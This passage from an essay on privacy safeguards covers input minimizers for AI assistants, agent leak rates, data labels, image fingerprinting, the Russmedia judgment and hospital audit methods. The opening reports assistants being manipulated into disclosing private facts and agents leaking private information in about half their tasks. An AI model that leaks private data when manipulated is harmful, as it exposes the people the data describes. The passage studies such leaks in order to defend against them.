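The minimizer made a large difference under manipulation and a small one otherwise. It also made the assistant less useful. With Gemini Ultra, the share of needed facts that got through fell by ten percentage points. The models tested are more than two years old, and current ones are probably harder to manipulate this way. The design's main protection doesn't depend on the model resisting manipulation, because an assistant can't repeat what it never received. However, Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an assistant may infer withheld information, such as a name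 from an email address.

The minimizer's performance then depends on how the task is described. When the researchers replaced specific descriptions, such as "respond to a pharmacist when booking a flu vaccination", with a general domain, such as "health care", the share of private facts withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6% on the full test, without any manipulation. A clinic that describes the task only as "payment", when the insurer wants proof for one particular drug, would probably have a similar problem.

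More recent agents still leak a lot when nothing limits what they see. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on 117 tasks each. They leaked private information in 51.7% of the tasks they didn't refuse, and scored 63.2% for usefulness. A restrictive instruction cut the leaks to 19.0% and raised usefulness to 78.9%. Protecting privacy evidently doesn't have to make an agent less useful, but a 19.0% leak rate would still be too high for a clinic.

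*CI-Work* (2026) gives another reason to restrict the input. When the researchers gave GPT-5 longer workplace records, it passed on more of what the recipient needed but also leaked more. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's device and keeps, blurs or removes each element before an agent sees it. The agent received about 12% of the elements, and the filter suppressed about 90% of the sensitive content that the agent didn't need for its task.

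A pattern-based classifier on the agent's output would add limited protection, because patterns are good at detecting explicit identifiers such as credit card numbers but nearly useless for contextual information such as personal preferences. Across the 12 agents in *AgentCIScope* (2026), the identifiers were already much safer than the contextual information.

### Labels that travel with data

The origin of a sentence gets lost when somebody copies it into another document, as with the buprenorphine note that may or may not have come from a federally assisted treatment programme. One remedy is to attach the origin to the data. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces this idea to "Hippocratic databases", which store purpose and consent with each item and enforce them when someone opens it. In related systems, every value carries a label, a combined value inherits the labels of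 its parts, and a policy limits where labelled data may go.

If a label lists the permitted recipients, the combination may go only to people on every list. Let R(x) be the recipients allowed for item x:

R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Maria Lopez's blood test may go to her, her endocrinologist and her insurer, and her therapy notes may go only to her and her therapist, then a summary of both may go only to her. Her endocrinologist can't receive even the blood test results in the summary unless the system can separate them from the therapy notes. Thornton and colleagues' gate has this problem from the start, because it labels whole documents.

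Restrictions of this kind can only accumulate. A report on the average HbA1c of 400 patients would inherit 400 labels, and perhaps nobody outside the clinic would be on all the lists. Someone therefore needs the authority to remove labels, for example after de-identification. Removing a label needs as much care as the original disclosure.

Labels also last only as long as the software carries them. If a nurse reads a labelled result on the screen and types it into an ordinary email, the email won't carry the label. A classifier can then recognise the email as a lab result and send it to the gate, but it can't recover where the result came from.

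| Design | When the decision falls | Where the context comes from | What happens if a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VACCINE | As the message leaves | Records of roles and permissions | Refusal |
| APLiance | Before any data moves | The company's written policy | Acceptance only if the fact can't matter |
| AirGapAgent | Before the assistant talks to the outsider | The user's description of the task | The user decides |
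| Travelling labels | Wherever data crosses a boundary | The label | Whatever the policy says about unlabelled data |

### Settling the context once

A person can sometimes judge the context once and let software find matching content, as with the unlawful posts in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. The best-known case is intimate images, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. StopNCII, a service run by the UK charity SWGfL, relies on that person to select the image on their own phone or computer. Software on the device computes a fingerprint of the image, and only the fingerprint goes to the participating platforms, which compare it with what users upload.

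PDQ, a widely used image fingerprint that Meta published in 2019, has 256 bits. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes only a few, so operators commonly count a difference of up to 31 bits as a match. Heavy cropping or editing can prevent a match.

The report changes p(x) in the error floor. Before the report, some uploads of the picture might have been lawful. Once the subject has said that nobody may publish it, nearly every upload is unlawful, and a program that sees only the image will rarely be wrong. The Lopez sentence can't be fingerprinted this way, because the clinic must still be able to send it to her endocrinologist.

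The weak point is that reports can be false. A politician could submit an embarrassing news photograph, and a platform that holds only the fingerprint won't know until somebody uploads a match and a reviewer looks at it. Platforms could require identification from everyone who reports an image, but that would scare off many victims and create a register of them. The EU's data protection board, the EDPB (2026), reports that some respondents to its consultation welcomed its position that platforms shouldn't have to identify people who report illegal content unless this is strictly necessary.

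### Checking the advertiser in *Russmedia*

A fingerprint would not have stopped the advertisement in *Russmedia*, because nobody had reported it before. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Data protection* (2025), an unidentified person placed it on 1 August 2018. Russmedia removed it within an hour of a woman's complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second court overturned the award because it considered the company a mere host.

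The Court of Justice held that Russmedia, the marketplace's operator, was responsible for the personal data as a controller under the GDPR. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, points to the terms of use, which let Russmedia copy, modify and pass on whatever its users posted, so it was publishing partly for its own purposes. EU law's immunity for hosts did not protect it, and removing the content quickly was not enough.

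The judgment excerpted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025) prescribes something close to the combined system above, with a check for sensitive data and then for identity or consent. Unlike that system, it treats an unknown result as a refusal. The Court considered an infringement very likely when the advertiser is someone other than the person the data describes and the site allows anonymous advertisements.

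It didn't specify how to check. Sending a code to the telephone number in the advertisement would have exposed this fraud, because the number was the woman's. This check would miss someone who used her photographs with a different number. Comparing the advertiser's identity document with the photographs would catch both, but the site would then hold a copy of an identity document from everyone who advertises sexual services there.

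It would also hold many others. On a site with 100,000 advertisements, 1,000 of which contain sensitive data, a classifier as good as the clinic's would find 970 of the sensitive ones and wrongly flag 1,980 others. Two thirds of the 2,950 advertisers who had to identify themselves would have posted nothing sensitive, while 30 sensitive advertisements would still appear unchecked. The category of sensitive data is also wide. The Court counted the claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive even though it was false, and a couple's advertisement for a flat could reveal their sexual orientation.

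EU law forbids general monitoring. Woods also points out that the Court said these duties don't amount to general monitoring but didn't explain why. A site presumably has to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones, which is a more open-ended task than comparing uploads with a database of known images.

Regulators have tried to limit what such checks collect. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously, and not to rely on the Digital Services Act alone as grounds for storing a user's age permanently. A marketplace could handle identity checks similarly by recording that the advertiser passed and then deleting the identity document.

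### Where to spend scarce review

Reviewers at the clinic see only the messages that the gate couldn't decide. If the recorded context is wrong, the gate can decide a message incorrectly without a reviewer seeing it, so someone has to check its decisions afterwards. Later checks are also needed because hospitals deliberately let staff open more patient records than strict rules would allow, since refusing access can harm a patient. Datta and colleagues cite cases of employees who used this freedom to look up celebrities, neighbours and relatives.

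No hospital can inspect every access to its records, so a proposed method called regret-minimizing audits divides the effort among types of access, such as those to celebrities' records and those to everyone else's. Auditing proceeds in rounds, which might each last a week, and the budget limits how many accesses of each type the auditor can inspect. Inspections cost money. Violations damage the hospital's reputation, and do more damage when the press or a regulator discovers them than when the auditor does.

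The program keeps a weight for each way of dividing the budget and picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it estimates how much every option would have lost, then raises the weights of those that did better than average and lowers the others. A common version multiplies each weight by 0.5 to the power of the option's loss. If there are two options that each start with a weight of 1, and they lose 0.2 and 0.6, their weights become 0.87 and 0.66, and the program has a 57% chance of choosing the first in the next round.

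Regret is the difference between the hospital's average loss and that of the best fixed division in hindsight, say 40% of inspections for celebrities and 60% for everyone else. With N options and T rounds, it is at most about

2√(2 ln N / T)

The bound holds even if the snoopers know the method and adapt to it. It shrinks towards zero over time, but slowly. With 11 options (0%, 10%, 20% and so on for celebrities) and losses scaled from 0 to 1, it is 0.61 after a year of weekly audits, which guarantees very little. It falls to 0.14 after 1,000 rounds, or 19 years of weekly audits. The method may do much better in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

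A fixed division may also be a poor benchmark if snooping shifts from one type of record to another. The program learns only from violations that are detected. If no one complains about colleagues reading their records, and auditors seldom sample those accesses, such accesses will look safer than they are.

### Keeping the records true

Each added source of context must be kept up to date. In a hospital with 500 staff, 25 might change jobs in a month. If the directory is two weeks behind, about 12 people have the wrong role listed at any given time, and the gate will consistently apply the wrong rules to them. The delay comes from the people who have to report the changes, because updating the stored facts is fast. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues found that changing the facts after every check raised the average time only from 0.9 to 1.6 milliseconds.

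False declarations are harder to correct. If choosing "treatment" gets an email out fastest, busy clerks will learn to choose it. An auditor can catch some false declarations by comparing declared purposes with the appointment book.

Emergencies need a different default because some requests can't wait for review. Suppose another hospital asks for Maria Lopez's insulin dose at three in the morning. HIPAA permits the disclosure for treatment, but the gate has no record of that hospital and no reviewer is available. Hospitals commonly provide an override for such cases. The doctor on duty states a reason, and the system releases the information at once and flags the disclosure for audit. This is safe only while overrides are rare enough for someone to read them all. An override for mail to employers would be much harder to justify, because few messages to an employer are that urgent.

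The system also creates new personal data. To decide about one sentence, it looks up who treats Maria Lopez, who insures her, where she works and what she has signed. A log entry such as "HIV result, to employer, refused" discloses nearly as much as the blocked message, even without its text. As long as such entries identify patients, they are protected health information, and the minimum-necessary requirement applies to the auditors who read them.
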